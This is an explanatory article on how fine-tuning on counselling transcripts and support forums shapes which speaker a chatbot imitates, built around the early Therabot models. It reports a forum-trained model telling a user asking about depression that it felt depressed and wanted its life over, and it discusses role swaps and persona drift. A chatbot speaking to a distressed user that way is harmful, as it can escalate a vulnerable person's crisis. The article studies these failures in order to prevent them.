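# Which speaker a language model learns to imitate when it is trained on conversations between helpers and clients

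## What does fine-tuning on a conversation teach a model?

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text. Chatbots run on such models. A developer who wants a chatbot to give advice or emotional support can take a general-purpose model and train it further on records of people getting help, such as counselling transcripts or forum threads. These records contain the words of both helpers (therapists, counsellors, assistants) and clients (patients, support seekers, users). The developer wants the model to talk like a helper, but it can learn to talk like either. Early versions of the therapy chatbot Therabot answered "I'm depressed" by saying that they were depressed too.

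Training on a conversation uses the same procedure as training on a newspaper article, so the procedure comes first.

### Predicting the next token

Models work with tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In English, most tokens are close to whole words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a model's probabilities for the token after "So long and thanks for" as 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To write text, the software picks a token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the phrase, and runs the model again on the result. If it adds "all", the most likely next token is "the", at 0.77. A chatbot's entire reply is generated this way, one token at a time.

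Training runs the model over text that somebody has already written. At each position the model produces its probabilities, and the training program looks up the probability *p* that it gave to the token that really comes next. The penalty is −log *p*. If the text goes on with "all", the penalty in the example is 0.82 (using natural logarithms). If it goes on with "that", the penalty is 2.53, because the model gave "that" only 0.08. The training loss is the average penalty over all *T* tokens of the text:

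$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position *t*, and everything to the right of the bar is the text before it. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside its network, slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats the process on more text. Jurafsky and Martin explain that during training the model always receives the true preceding text rather than its own guesses, which is called teacher forcing. At a counsellor's third reply, for example, the context is what the client and the counsellor actually wrote up to that point.

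A base model is a model trained only to predict text, using an enormous amount of it, much of it from the web. It continues documents, which is different from answering questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows what one large base model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote after the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output starts with George W. Bush and then continues through the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and a couple of dated news items. Jurafsky and Martin take another example from early work with GPT. The prompt asked for an explanation of the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, and the model produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is useless as an answer, but it is a reasonable continuation in the voice of the person asking, since a page with one such request may well be a list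 of them.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. In its simplest form, the developer continues training on the new texts with the same loss formula. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on requests paired with suitable responses, often tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs, so that it replies as an assistant. The change can happen quickly. In an exercise that Lambert supplies with the book, a base model with a billion parameters at first rambles, repeats the prompt and produces garbled speaker markers. After a few hundred training steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and stops where it should.

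### One exchange, token by token

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on counselling dialogues, and one of them is this (invented) exchange of four turns, a turn being one uninterrupted contribution by one speaker. As plain text it reads:

> I feel low all the time. When did that start? In March, after my brother moved out. Who do you talk to now?

A human reader can easily tell that the client complains, the helper asks, the client explains, and the helper asks again, but nothing in the text marks where the speaker changes. The text is a string of 28 tokens, if every word and punctuation mark counts as one.

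The model has to predict "I" from nothing but a marker for the start of the text. Then it has to predict "feel" from "I", "low" from "I feel", and so on to the full stop. All seven of these tokens are the client's, and each adds its penalty to the loss. Next comes "When", which is harder, because a good prediction has to allow for the client having finished as well as for what a helper might say first. If the model gave most of its probability to another sentence from the client ("I can't sleep", say), the penalty at "When" is large. At "did" and "that" it drops, since a question has plainly begun. After the question mark the speaker changes again and nine more client tokens follow, each with its own penalty. Some made-up probabilities show the bookkeeping:

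| Text so far ends in | Next token | Speaker | *p* | −log *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I feel | low | client | 0.02 | 3.9 |
| all the time. | When | helper | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| When did that | start | helper | 0.30 | 1.2 |
| In March, after my | brother | client | 0.05 | 3.0 |

The "speaker" column is there for the reader. The loss has nothing corresponding to it. One can sort the terms by speaker afterwards,

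$$L = \frac{1}{28}\Big(\underbrace{\sum_{\text{client}} -\log p}_{16\ \text{terms}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{\text{helper}} -\log p}_{12\ \text{terms}}\Big)$$

but the training program adds them all up regardless. It adjusts the weights to make "my brother moved out" more probable after "In March, after" by exactly the rule that makes "Who do you talk to now?" more probable after that. In this exchange 57% of the terms come from the client, and in general whichever party talks more contributes more of the loss. (A developer can leave the client's terms out, a practice known as loss masking, and *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) describes this as the most common choice in instruction tuning. The plain loss above counts everyone.)

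Developers of chatbots rarely feed in conversations as bare strings like this one. They use a chat template, a fixed pattern that turns a list of messages into a single string and puts role labels into it. A role label is a marker in the text that identifies the next speaker. The traditional roles, as Lambert lists them, are "system" for background instructions that the person chatting does not see, "user" for that person's messages, and "assistant" for the model's. So the client becomes the user and the helper becomes the assistant. With the markers put into words, the same exchange looks like this:

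> (user's turn opens) I feel low all the time. (turn closes) (assistant's turn opens) When did that start? (turn closes) (user's turn opens) In March, after my brother moved out. (turn closes) (assistant's turn opens) Who do you talk to now? (turn closes)

With the markers added, the exchange is still one sequence. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) used a pattern of this kind to fit conversations with any number of turns into a single input. Templates differ, but if each marker is one token, the exchange has grown from 28 tokens to 36. Under the plain loss, the model also learns to predict the markers, including the closing marker after the client's full stop and the marker that then opens the assistant's turn.

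The labels make "When" easier to predict. In the bare string, the model had to infer a change of speaker from a full stop that could equally have been followed by more complaint. In the labelled string, the marker just before "When" shows who is speaking, so the model only has to predict what a helper would ask. All sixteen client tokens still count in training, so the model still learns to write the client's words, now as the kind of text that follows the user's marker.

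### Which voice comes out

After fine-tuning, the developer has a rule for turning any context into probabilities for the next token, which does not commit the model to one speaker. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares this to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is supposed to think of an object. If the player gives up and asks for the answer, the chatbot names something that fits all its earlier replies. If the player regenerates that answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, because the conversation had narrowed the possibilities without ever fixing one object. The paper argues that a model likewise maintains a range of possible speakers consistent with the text so far, and that more text narrows the range.

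Ordinary probability theory gives a way of writing this down. Let *v* stand for a voice, such as "the client, carrying on" or "the helper, replying". Then

$$p(\text{next}\mid\text{context})=\sum_{v}\,p(v\mid\text{context})\;p(\text{next}\mid\text{context},v)$$

The first factor is how strongly the context points to each voice, and the second is what that voice would write. (This describes the model's output. Shanahan and colleagues are careful not to claim that the network stores an explicit list of characters, and the formula does not need one.)

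Another invented example shows how fast the spread can narrow. Suppose that after "I feel low all the time." in an unlabelled string, the model's probabilities put a weight of 0.3 on the client carrying on and 0.7 on a helper replying. Suppose also that the client's sentences open with "I" 30% of the time and the helper's 10%. If the software draws "I" as the next token, the weight on the client rises to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.07), or 0.56. If it then draws "feel", which has a probability of 0.2 after the client's "I" and 0.02 after the helper's, the weight on the client rises to 0.93. Two common words have made the client the likelier speaker, because each token the model produces becomes part of the context for the next.

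Chatbot designers set up the context so that the model is likely to reply as a helpful assistant. Even a base model will act as a rough assistant if its input looks like a transcript of a conversation with one. Shanahan and colleagues describe a prompt that opens with a preamble about the characters, followed by sample dialogue in which each part starts with a name and a colon, as in a play. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, mention an earlier prompt made of fourteen conversations in which the assistant behaves helpfully. The model is still predicting text, and a helpful reply is the most probable continuation of such a document. With an instruction-tuned model, the software relies mainly on the chat template. It places the client's message under the user's label, adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and lets the model write until it produces a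 closing marker.

The same method can also make a model write as the user. *Magpie* (2024) gives an example template for Llama 3 8B Instruct that contains a user's question and the assistant's answer, then ends with the marker that opens a user's turn. The model then writes the user's follow-up question, even though its maker trained it to reply as an assistant.

The question of whom the model imitates therefore has two parts. The first is which voices the model learned to produce in training, and how well. The second is which of those voices the current context elicits. The fine-tuning conversations only partly determine the first, because the base model had already learned many voices. Marks and colleagues point out that predicting a web forum discussion means simulating the people in it, including their goals and writing styles. A model may predict clients very well but never speak as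 one, because every reply it writes starts after the assistant's marker. And if the training text held hardly any good helpers, even a correctly placed marker may elicit a poor one.

### Role swap and persona drift

A role swap occurs when the model speaks as the other party in the conversation. For example, a client writes that she has not slept for a week, and the chatbot replies, "I haven't slept either. What do you think I should do?" The reply is fluent and on topic, but it is what a client would say to a helper. *Am I Me or You?* (2021) describes dialogue models that take over their partner's name, role or activities. In one example, a model playing a guest answered as if it were the thief it was talking to.

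Persona drift is a model's gradual departure from its trained character during a conversation, whether or not the model becomes more like the other party. For example, a chatbot might begin by asking sensible questions about a client's quarrel with his employer, then forty messages later call the employer evil and the client its dearest friend. It no longer behaves like the helper its developer trained, even though it has never spoken as the client.

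Papers measure drift from slightly different starting points. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), drift is movement away from the personality that the model's provider specified, and in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), it is movement away from the assistant persona. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for divergence from whatever role the model has been assigned. In this broader sense, a model told to play a difficult client also drifts if it slides back into being a polite assistant, so it matters which sense a result relies on.

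A role swap can happen in the first reply, whereas drift by definition takes several turns. Drift can also end in a role swap, as it would have if the chatbot in the quarrel had slowly begun to complain about its own boss and ask the client for advice.

A model can also answer as someone other than the helper or the client. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) uses "role confusion" for a model that answers as a character in the user's story. For example, if a woman described an argument with her sister, the model might reply as the sister.

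## What went wrong when Therabot learned from forums and therapy sessions?

Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, has been developing Therabot in his laboratory since 2019, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). ChatGPT was then three years away, but language models that wrote fluent text already existed, and Jacobson planned to fine-tune one on conversations about mental health. His team first tried two kinds of conversation that other people had already produced: forum threads and filmed therapy sessions. Neither gave the team a chatbot that it could put in front of a patient. (The version that later went through a clinical trial learned from dialogues that the team wrote itself.)

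### The forum model

The first training set consisted of hundreds of thousands of conversations from peer-to-peer forums, where people with mental health problems write to one another without a professional present. Jacobson recounts the first test in *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (2025), from the podcast What's Your Problem? The test question was "I'm feeling depressed. What should I do?" The model gave no advice and wrote that it felt depressed every day and had a hard time getting out of bed, finishing with "I just want my life to be over." Jacobson told another podcast, Depresh Mode, that the reply was escalating things, since the model brought up death in response to a question about depression.

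The team trained Therabot on forum threads partly because training takes a great deal of text, and threads are easy to get, while records of therapy are usually confidential. Research also suggested that forums help the people who use them. Jacobson mentions that members of cancer survivor networks had better mental health than survivors without access to one. The researchers hoped the model would learn supportive, empowering ways of talking, according to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report.

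However, that research measured what happens to people who join a forum, and a chatbot does not reproduce a forum. Jacobson attributes the benefit to hearing from others who have gone through the same illness. If a cancer survivor writes that she is frightened before every scan, another survivor's "so am I" can comfort her because it is true and comes from someone who has got through several scans already. The same words from a chatbot are false and don't come from a fellow patient. A forum can therefore help its members even if most of its posts would be poor replies from a helper.

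The forum model spoke as a person in need of help. It may have swapped roles and continued as the person who asked the question. It may also have been imitating another member who responded with her own troubles, since people who respond to posts about depression are often depressed themselves. The reply that Jacobson reports fits both explanations.

### The therapy-session model

For the second attempt, the team turned from laypeople to professionals and obtained thousands of psychotherapy training videos, which student psychologists watch to learn how a session should go. Each video shows a psychologist or other mental health provider working with a patient, who is either an actor or a real patient who agreed to be filmed.

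The team asked the new model the same question, and it replied "mm-hmm". When the tester pressed for an answer, it prompted her to go on. Then, usually within three to five turns, it attributed her problems to her relationship with her mother, or with her parents more generally, although she had not mentioned her mother. Clinicians judged about one in ten of this model's replies acceptable.

This time the model was imitating the right speaker, the therapist. Therapists do say "mm-hmm" and "go on", and some of them do trace their patients' troubles to their parents. Jacobson says these habits belong in face-to-face conversation. There, a therapist says "mm-hmm" with a nod and a look, often while the client is in the middle of a story, to show that they are following. A session transcript leaves out the nod and the look. In a text chat, a client who has sent a question and waited for an answer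 gets only a syllable or two.

A model can lower its training loss by picking up this habit. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 15% of the therapists' turns in the transcripts are "mm-hmm" and the other 85% are spread over thousands of different sentences, each rare. Then "mm-hmm" is by far the most likely single reply, even though therapists usually say something else. It also fits after almost anything a client might say, unlike "Did you sleep last night?" A weak model that can't use much of what the client said will still predict fairly well if it gives "mm-hmm" a high probability everywhere. If the software that generates the replies favours the most likely words, as it often does, the chatbot will say "mm-hmm" even more often than the therapists did.

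The remark about the mother may have a similar origin, although nobody has tested this. A therapist normally makes such a remark after hearing a good deal about the client's childhood. A model can learn that these remarks are common in therapy without learning what has to come before them.

Videos used to teach real therapists can be the wrong material for a model, which puzzled Jacob Goldstein, the host of What's Your Problem? A student watching the video sees the therapist's face and hears the tone of voice, but a model trained on text gets neither. Therapy can also start slowly. Jacobson told Depresh Mode that psychologists may interview a new patient for three or even six hours before starting treatment. His team found early on that people using a chatbot would not accept answering question after question and getting nothing back. So a model that reproduced a therapist's pace perfectly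 would still have failed with its users.

The one-in-ten figure needs some care for the same reason. A reply counted as acceptable only if it was both personalised and clinically appropriate. "Mm-hmm" can be appropriate in a session, but it can never be personalised, so the score measures whether the replies suited a chat more than how closely the model imitated therapists. It would help to know how the therapists' own lines from the videos would have scored by the same standard, but Jacobson doesn't give that figure.

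### How good is the evidence?

Almost all the public information about these two models comes from interviews Jacobson gave from memory. On both podcasts he said he was paraphrasing the forum model's reply, and on Depresh Mode he added that he did not have the transcript in front of him. The versions of the reply differ slightly, but all include a wish for life to be over. One mentions lacking the energy to get out of bed, while the one in The Star, which prints the exchange as a dialogue, expresses doubt about wanting to.

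An article in The Daily Beast, apparently from 2022, already includes that wish and the second model's habit of blaming parents, so Jacobson did not invent the story for the publicity around the 2025 clinical trial. It is still one researcher's account of a few replies. He does not say how many times the team questioned the forum model or how often it answered this way.

The accounts also describe the second dataset differently. The Daily Beast calls it psychotherapy transcripts, which sounds like records of ordinary treatment, while Jacobson spoke in 2025 of training videos, some of them with actors. The Star describes transcripts of educational footage, which reconciles the two, since a text model can learn from videos only once they are transcribed. If the transcripts came from teaching videos, they may well contain more interpretations per hour than ordinary therapy, because a teaching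 video has to demonstrate a technique in a limited time. The model's tendency to blame the mother quickly could then come from how people teach therapy rather than how they practise it.

Jacobson does not name the two early models or give their size. He also does not say whether the training text carried role labels, or whether the team left the clients' words out of the loss. No technical paper on either model seems to exist. The version used in the clinical trial is better documented. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) lists that version's components as Falcon-7B and LLaMA 2-70B, two models with openly available weights. Jacobson named the same two families to Hepburn, in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*. Both models came out in 2023, so the team cannot have used them in 2019. Accounts of the trial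 version also conflict, because Jacobson's colleague Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist, told Valley News (2026) that the team had trained its own model from scratch.

Jacobson blames the data and says the models were fine. The replies partly support him, because when given the same question, the model trained on sufferers answered like a sufferer and the model trained on therapists answered with a therapist's mannerisms. But he has not described how the team prepared the forum threads. If nothing in the text showed who was asking and who was answering, better preparation might have produced a usable, if amateur, helper from the same threads. If the team did label the speakers, the case against the forums is much stronger.

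### What other teams found with similar data

Das, Selek and colleagues (2022) used nearly the same kinds of training data and published the details in *Conversational Bots for Psychotherapy*. They collected 68,835 posts and 809,646 comments from mental health forums on Reddit, and transcripts of 1,130 counselling and therapy training videos. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, first on the forum material and then on the transcripts. They also trained DialoGPT, a related model already trained on 147 million Reddit conversations, on the transcripts alone.

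A psychiatrist and a psychologist then read 30 short conversations from the three best systems. They preferred DialoGPT but complained of unhealthy advice that therapists are taught to avoid, and Das and colleagues describe most of the output as generic advice or information. The two judges agreed only modestly (0.286 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their complaints were about chatbots that helped badly, and the paper's discussion of them does not mention a chatbot that claimed to be depressed, even though the systems were apparently trained to produce the next line of a conversation regardless of who was speaking. This is weak evidence about forums, because every system the judges reviewed had also learned from therapy videos.

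The experiment also shows that a model can resemble its training data and still give bad advice. Das and colleagues used a score called BLEU-2, which counts the words and pairs of words that a reply shares with the one in the real transcript. On the therapy videos, the two DialoGPT systems that were sent to the judges scored above 16, while the human replies used as a baseline scored about 12. The models were closer to the transcripts than people were by this measure, but the clinicians still found their advice unhealthy.

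Wang, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation of Generative Pre-Training Model-Based Therapy Chatbot for Caregivers*, compared a model before and after fine-tuning on real sessions. They began in September 2019, the year Therabot began, with the largest version of GPT-2 then available (345 million parameters). They had transcripts of 306 sessions between therapists and 152 people caring for a relative with dementia. After removing duplicates and sessions that were not really therapy, they fine-tuned the model on 179 of the remaining 239 and held back 60 for testing.

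The researchers tested both versions of the model by having them reply to single caregiver remarks from the held-back sessions. They used only remarks that the therapist had answered with some encouragement, identified by words such as "good", "yeah" and "nice", which left 308 pairs of remark and reply. The paper does not state whether the training loss covered the caregivers' turns or only the therapists', and its description of the fine-tuning does not mention role labels or loss masking.

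The first result was bad. Before fine-tuning, 5.8% of the model's replies contained no English words at all, only strings of question marks and the like. After fine-tuning, the share was 40.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the transcripts, full of broken sentences, were too unlike the tidy web pages from which GPT-2 had learned. They also had less than 7 megabytes of transcripts, against the 40 gigabytes of text in GPT-2's original training. They set aside every pair in which either version had failed in this way and compared the remaining 177 with what the therapists had said:

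| Measure | Therapists | GPT-2 before fine-tuning | GPT-2 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 14.05 | 75.23 | 18.44 |
| Negative adjectives | −1.04 | 0.19 | −0.24 |
| Positive adjectives | 1.72 | −0.07 | 0.32 |
| Joy | 2.82 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Positive nouns | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.02 |
| Fear and disgust | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Failure | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Friends and family | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
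| Trust verbs | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

(The rows below the first are scores from a program that looks up words in lists of emotional vocabulary. They are the eight scores, out of ten, on which the three sets of replies differed significantly.)

After fine-tuning, the model's replies were close in length to the therapists', and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. For example, when a caregiver described becoming close to her brother while they looked after their mother, the therapist said, "That's great," and the fine-tuned model wrote only "Wow!" The original GPT-2 produced a long passage. It began by asking what she had promised her mother, then inserted the label "B:" and answered the question itself, as a caregiver who loved her mother very much. It was writing both sides of the conversation, as one would expect of a base model.

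Fine-tuning moved the model's emotional vocabulary towards the therapists' on six of the eight scores in the table. It moved the model away only on words for friends and family and on verbs of trust. The original model differed significantly from the therapists on seven of the eight scores, and the fine-tuned model on five. Wang and colleagues correctly describe both versions as more negative or less positive than the therapists, but that summary doesn't show this improvement.

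The comparison was also biased against both versions. Wang and colleagues chose moments when the therapist happened to be encouraging, so a second therapist answering the same remarks would probably have scored as less positive too. The word lists can also mark down a decent reply. One caregiver said she had calmed a family quarrel by telling people it was about their mother and not about them. The therapist said, "That is so great, that is so healthy!" The fine-tuned model wrote, "Yeah. I'm sure it was stressful for many people." Wang and colleagues present this as an example of negativity, but many clients would take it as sympathy.

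One flaw instead favored the fine-tuned model. The training sessions came from 123 caregivers and the test sessions from 52, a total of 175, but the whole collection included only 152 people. At least 23 caregivers must therefore have had sessions in both sets, which gave the model an advantage with them that it would not have with strangers.

Training on therapy transcripts had mixed results. Two in five replies were unusable, but the rest were closer to a therapist's than before. How good that is depends on the standard. Wang and colleagues count "Wow!" in the model's favour because it is about as short as what the therapist said and serves the same purpose. Jacobson counted "mm-hmm" as a failure because he was considering what a person typing to a chatbot would gain from it.

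Wang and colleagues did not check whether the replies sounded like the therapist or the caregiver. Most of the fine-tuned replies they print could come from a therapist, but "I've thought about that. If I?" could just as well come from a caregiver. In one printed pair, the transcript itself seems to swap the speakers. The supposed caregiver hopes that "this will be a little bit of help to you" and will not take up too much time, and the supposed therapist responds that she likes it already. The fine-tuned model replied to that remark with "Well, thank you", which is what a client would say.

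## Why would a model answer in the client's voice?

At least four faults can make a model talk like a client. The people who wrote the replies in its training data may have been suffering themselves. The text may have missing or incorrect speaker labels. Clients may have written most of the words that count towards the loss. Or the model may be repeating what the client has just typed. The output can look alike in all four cases, but the repairs differ. For example, relabeling the speakers in a forum won't fix the problem if it comes from repliers who were unhappy themselves.

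### The repliers were suffering too

Take the question that Jacobson's team put to Therabot, "I'm feeling depressed. What should I do?" Suppose that a forum holds 100 replies to posts of this kind, that 60 of them open with the replier's own distress, and that all the speaker labels are correct. (These numbers are invented, as are the other probabilities worked out for this question.) If a model gives a distressed opening the probability *p*, and all other openings together 1 − *p*, its average penalty for this choice is

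$$-0.6\log p-0.4\log(1-p)$$

This comes to 0.98 at *p* = 0.9 and 0.69 at *p* = 0.5, and is lowest, at 0.67, when *p* = 0.6. Training therefore moves the model towards the proportion in the data, and about 60% of its answers will open with distress. Loss masking doesn't change this, because it removes only the asker's words from the loss, and the repliers wrote the distressed openings.

Helpers and clients do sometimes swap roles in real conversations. Michaels, Tonge and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing loneliness forum posts, the comments they elicit*, include an exchange from r/Lonely, a Reddit forum. A woman wrote that it was her 34th birthday and that she had no real friends. Another member wished her a happy birthday, then described their own a few days earlier, which they had spent working and reading, with no visitors. She thanked them and comforted them in turn, saying she was sorry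 about their friends.

Counts of how often peer supporters talk about themselves come mainly from one-to-one chats. *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (2021) describes ESConv, a collection of text chats between people with problems and peer supporters who had taken a tutorial. The supporters talked about themselves in 1,396 of their messages, or 9.4%. In *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026), Gong, Huang and colleagues had a language model label a larger release of the same chats and found a rate of 11.9%. They found about a tenth of that rate, 1.2%, in two collections with professional counsellors, one of which consisted of demonstration sessions. Professional custom probably explains much of the gap. *Perspectives and Experiences of Stakeholders on Self-Disclosure of Peers* describes self-disclosure by therapists as a rare practice that calls for caution and that Freudian tradition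 opposed outright.

But people can talk about themselves without expressing distress. Gong and colleagues also labelled the emotion in each turn, and the most common negative emotion among the ESConv supporters was stress, at 1.5% of turns. *‘In my experience …’* examines forum posts in which people explicitly appeal to their own experience, and 87% of those posts gave information. For example, someone might write that a drug took six weeks to work. A model that copied this would make a false claim about its past, but it wouldn't sound depressed.

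Open forums may be gloomier than chats with trained supporters. *Exploring Self-Identified Counseling Expertise in Online Support Forums* (Lahnala, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) compared 92,698 comments by ordinary Reddit members with 9,685 by mental health professionals who had answered in the same threads. The members used "I" and "we" more often, wrote more about the past and used more negative emotional language, while the professionals used "you" more often and wrote more about the future. The two groups' language still overlapped a good deal, and a program using only word counts could tell a professional's comment from a member's 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

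None of these studies reports how many forum replies open with the replier's own distress, so the figure of 60 in 100 could easily be too high. A developer can count such openings in a sample of the training replies, remove them, and train again with everything else unchanged. If the retrained model no longer produces complaints, they came from the repliers.

### The text does not show who is speaking

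Training on therapy transcripts can produce the same failure even if the therapist never complains. Clients pause and start again, so a client's line is often followed by another from the same client. Suppose this happens 40% of the time, and 80% of those further lines express distress. If nothing in the text marks the speaker, the model has a 32% chance (0.4 × 0.8) of following "I'm feeling depressed. What should I do?" with more distress.

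Now suppose that the transcript has labels and that 3% of them are swapped, so that some of the client's words stand under the assistant's label. The chance falls to 0.03 × 0.8, or about 0.02. Both results weight each speaker's distress by the chance that this speaker wrote the next words, as in the earlier formula for voices. The same sum covers a case that matters for Therabot, a forum without labels:

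| Training text (invented figures) | Client wrote the next words | Distress if client | Distress if helper | Distressed reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum, correct labels | 0 | – | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Forum, no labels | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.68 |
| Therapy transcript, no labels | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Therapy transcript, 3% of labels swapped | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.02 |

Labels make a large difference to the therapy transcript and little to the forum, where the replies are distressed anyway.

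The assumption that 80% of clients' lines express distress is at least plausible for support forums. Barak and Gluck-Ofri (2007), in *Degree and Reciprocity of Self-Disclosure in Online Forums*, had three therapists rate 120 opening posts from Israeli forums on cancer, bereavement and adolescents' emotional troubles. About 87% expressed some feeling, and 53% expressed deep ones such as fear or pain. The 40% is a guess, and probably too high for this prompt, because after "What should I do?" you would expect someone else to speak next.

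Wrong labels often get in when software turns a recording into a transcript. One program divides the recording by speaker, a step called diarisation, and another decides which speaker is the therapist. *Automated Evaluation Of Psychotherapy Skills Using Speech And Language Technologies* (2021) reports tests of such a system on counselling sessions. When the researchers supplied the correct speaker turns, the system identified the therapist in every session. When it had to find the turns itself, it got the roles wrong in seven sessions of one test set. In those seven, it had attributed an average of 42.5% of the speech to the wrong person, close to the 50% expected from random guessing between two speakers. The researchers suspect that the two voices were too similar.

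Therapy recordings cause other problems for this software. *Role-guided Speaker Deletion Verification in Clinical Psychiatry Speech Recordings* (2026) lists emotional speech, clinicians who mirror a patient's mood, and brief listening noises such as "mm-hmm". Errors in dividing the speech by speaker carry over into everything that uses the result.

Knowing how therapists and patients usually talk helps software identify who is speaking. In *Linguistically Aided Speaker Diarization Using Speaker Role Information* (2019), adding this knowledge to a system that had relied on sound alone cut its error rate by 29%. But the method could introduce its own bias. If a therapist says something personal, the software may attribute it to the patient because it resembles what patients usually say.

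The effect of the errors also depends on how they are spread. The 0.02 in the table assumes that the swapped labels are scattered across turns. If instead 3 sessions in 100 have every label reversed and the other 97 are correct, the words under the user's label in the reversed sessions are a therapist's. A prompt with "I'm feeling depressed" under that label therefore looks like one of the correct sessions, and the model should almost never answer it as a client. A developer who tests only with complaints would miss the problem, which would appear when a user typed something that therapists say, such as "How long have you felt this way?" Nearly all the training examples with that question under the user's label would come from reversed sessions, where a client's answer comes next, so the model would answer as a client too.

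A developer can check the labels by comparing a sample of transcripts with the recordings. In the transcripts that Wang and colleagues used, one printed pair looks reversed. To test whether bad labels caused the bad replies, a developer would correct the labels and retrain the model on the same words.

### Client text outweighs helper text

A surplus of client words in the loss can make a model answer as a client only when the model disregards the assistant's label. To use invented figures again, suppose the model follows the label 95% of the time and otherwise writes like a random stretch of the transcript. If clients supply 70% of the words and 80% of client text expresses distress, the chance of a distressed reply is 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 2.8%. If clients supply 30% of the words, the chance is 1.2%. The imbalance more than doubles the failure rate, but the rate is small either way. A shortage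 of helper text is more likely to make the model a clumsy helper than to make it answer as a client.

Clients do not always write more than helpers. In ESConv, seekers sent more messages than supporters (16,555 against 14,855), but supporters' messages were longer. Based on message counts and average lengths, supporters wrote about 54% of the text. On r/Lonely, Michaels and colleagues collected 1.3 million comments on 209,430 posts, an average of more than six per post.

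A developer can test for this fault by changing only the weight of the clients' words in the loss, keeping the text and labels the same. If the model replies like a client less often as that weight falls, the imbalance was contributing.

### The model echoes the client

A model can also pick up the client's voice from the current conversation. Language models tend to repeat words from their context, and a client's message is full of words like "I" and "depressed". This can happen even when the training data has good helpers and correct labels.

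The clearest examples come from a fantasy game in *Am I Me or You?*, where the context gave the model its character's name and a description. Playing a castle's kitchen helper, the model begged a hunter for a piece of meat and then called itself "just a poor hunter". When it named itself, "hunter" had a probability of 0.39 and "helper" 0.12. When the model playing a guest claimed to be a thief, "thief" had 0.39 and "guest" 0.23. The researchers relate these slips to such models' general tendency to repeat and to how little word order affects them. If word order has little effect, a context in which a hunter talks to a helper looks much the same to the model as one with the roles reversed.

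Forum data could strengthen the habit if people there answer disclosure with disclosure, but the evidence on whether they do conflicts. Barak and Gluck-Ofri paired 240 opening posts with the first reply to each and found that the more feeling the post disclosed, the more the reply did (a correlation of 0.53). Their sample included forums on topics as different as bereavement, motorcycles and Harry Potter. That mix would create some correlation even if nobody was reciprocating, although they report a similar pattern within the support forums and within the others. An experiment in *What You Say Is What You Get* also found more self-disclosure in replies to posts that revealed something about how the writers saw themselves.

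Yang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *The Channel Matters*, used software to score the negative disclosure in each message on the Cancer Survivors Network, a peer-support forum. More distressed senders received more distressed answers in private messages, but in public threads the distress in the opening post did not predict the distress in the first reply. Developers collecting forum data will usually have only the public threads, so a model trained on that data may learn less mirroring than the smaller studies suggest.

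Echoing is the easiest fault to test for, because the test needs no retraining. A researcher can give the same model a message from a client who can't sleep, then one from a client who can't eat, and see whether the troubles it claims to have change to match. The researcher can also ask "What helps with low mood?", which contains no "I" and no complaint. A model trained on sufferers' replies might still claim to be miserable, but an echoing model would have nothing to repeat.

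### Which fault did the forum model have?

Echoing explains little of Therabot's forum reply. The question included the word "depressed", but the reply added trouble getting out of bed and the wish for life to be over. A surplus of client text in the training data isn't a good explanation either, since forum threads can contain plenty of replies.

The sufferers' replies are the best explanation, mostly because they require the fewest assumptions. Jacobson's team had chosen forums where people with mental health problems answer one another, and enough distressed answers would have caused the failure even with perfect labels. The next model offers some support as well. It answered the same question as a therapist would. If the team's preparation had lost track of the speakers, that model should sometimes have answered as a patient, about a third of the time on the invented figures, and Jacobson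 mentions no such reply. (He doesn't say whether the team prepared the two datasets in the same way.)

If this is right, the forum model sounded like a client because the people who answered were unwell, not because it swapped roles. It would still have been imitating the person who answers, as its developers intended.

A competing explanation is that the model was still writing the first post and never reached the answer. Forum posts often have a title and a body. "I'm feeling depressed. What should I do?" could well be a title, and the body could naturally begin by describing how bad every day feels. If the training text ran titles, bodies and replies together, the model would continue with the body nearly every time.

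Therabot's reply fits this reading rather well. Yang and colleagues found more negative disclosure in opening posts than in replies, and a wish for life to be over is an extremely negative disclosure. Jacobson's paraphrase of the reply also contains nothing addressed to the person asking, whereas the lonely member on r/Lonely began with "Happy Birthday!" But Jacobson was paraphrasing from memory and could easily have dropped a "me too", so this second clue is weak.

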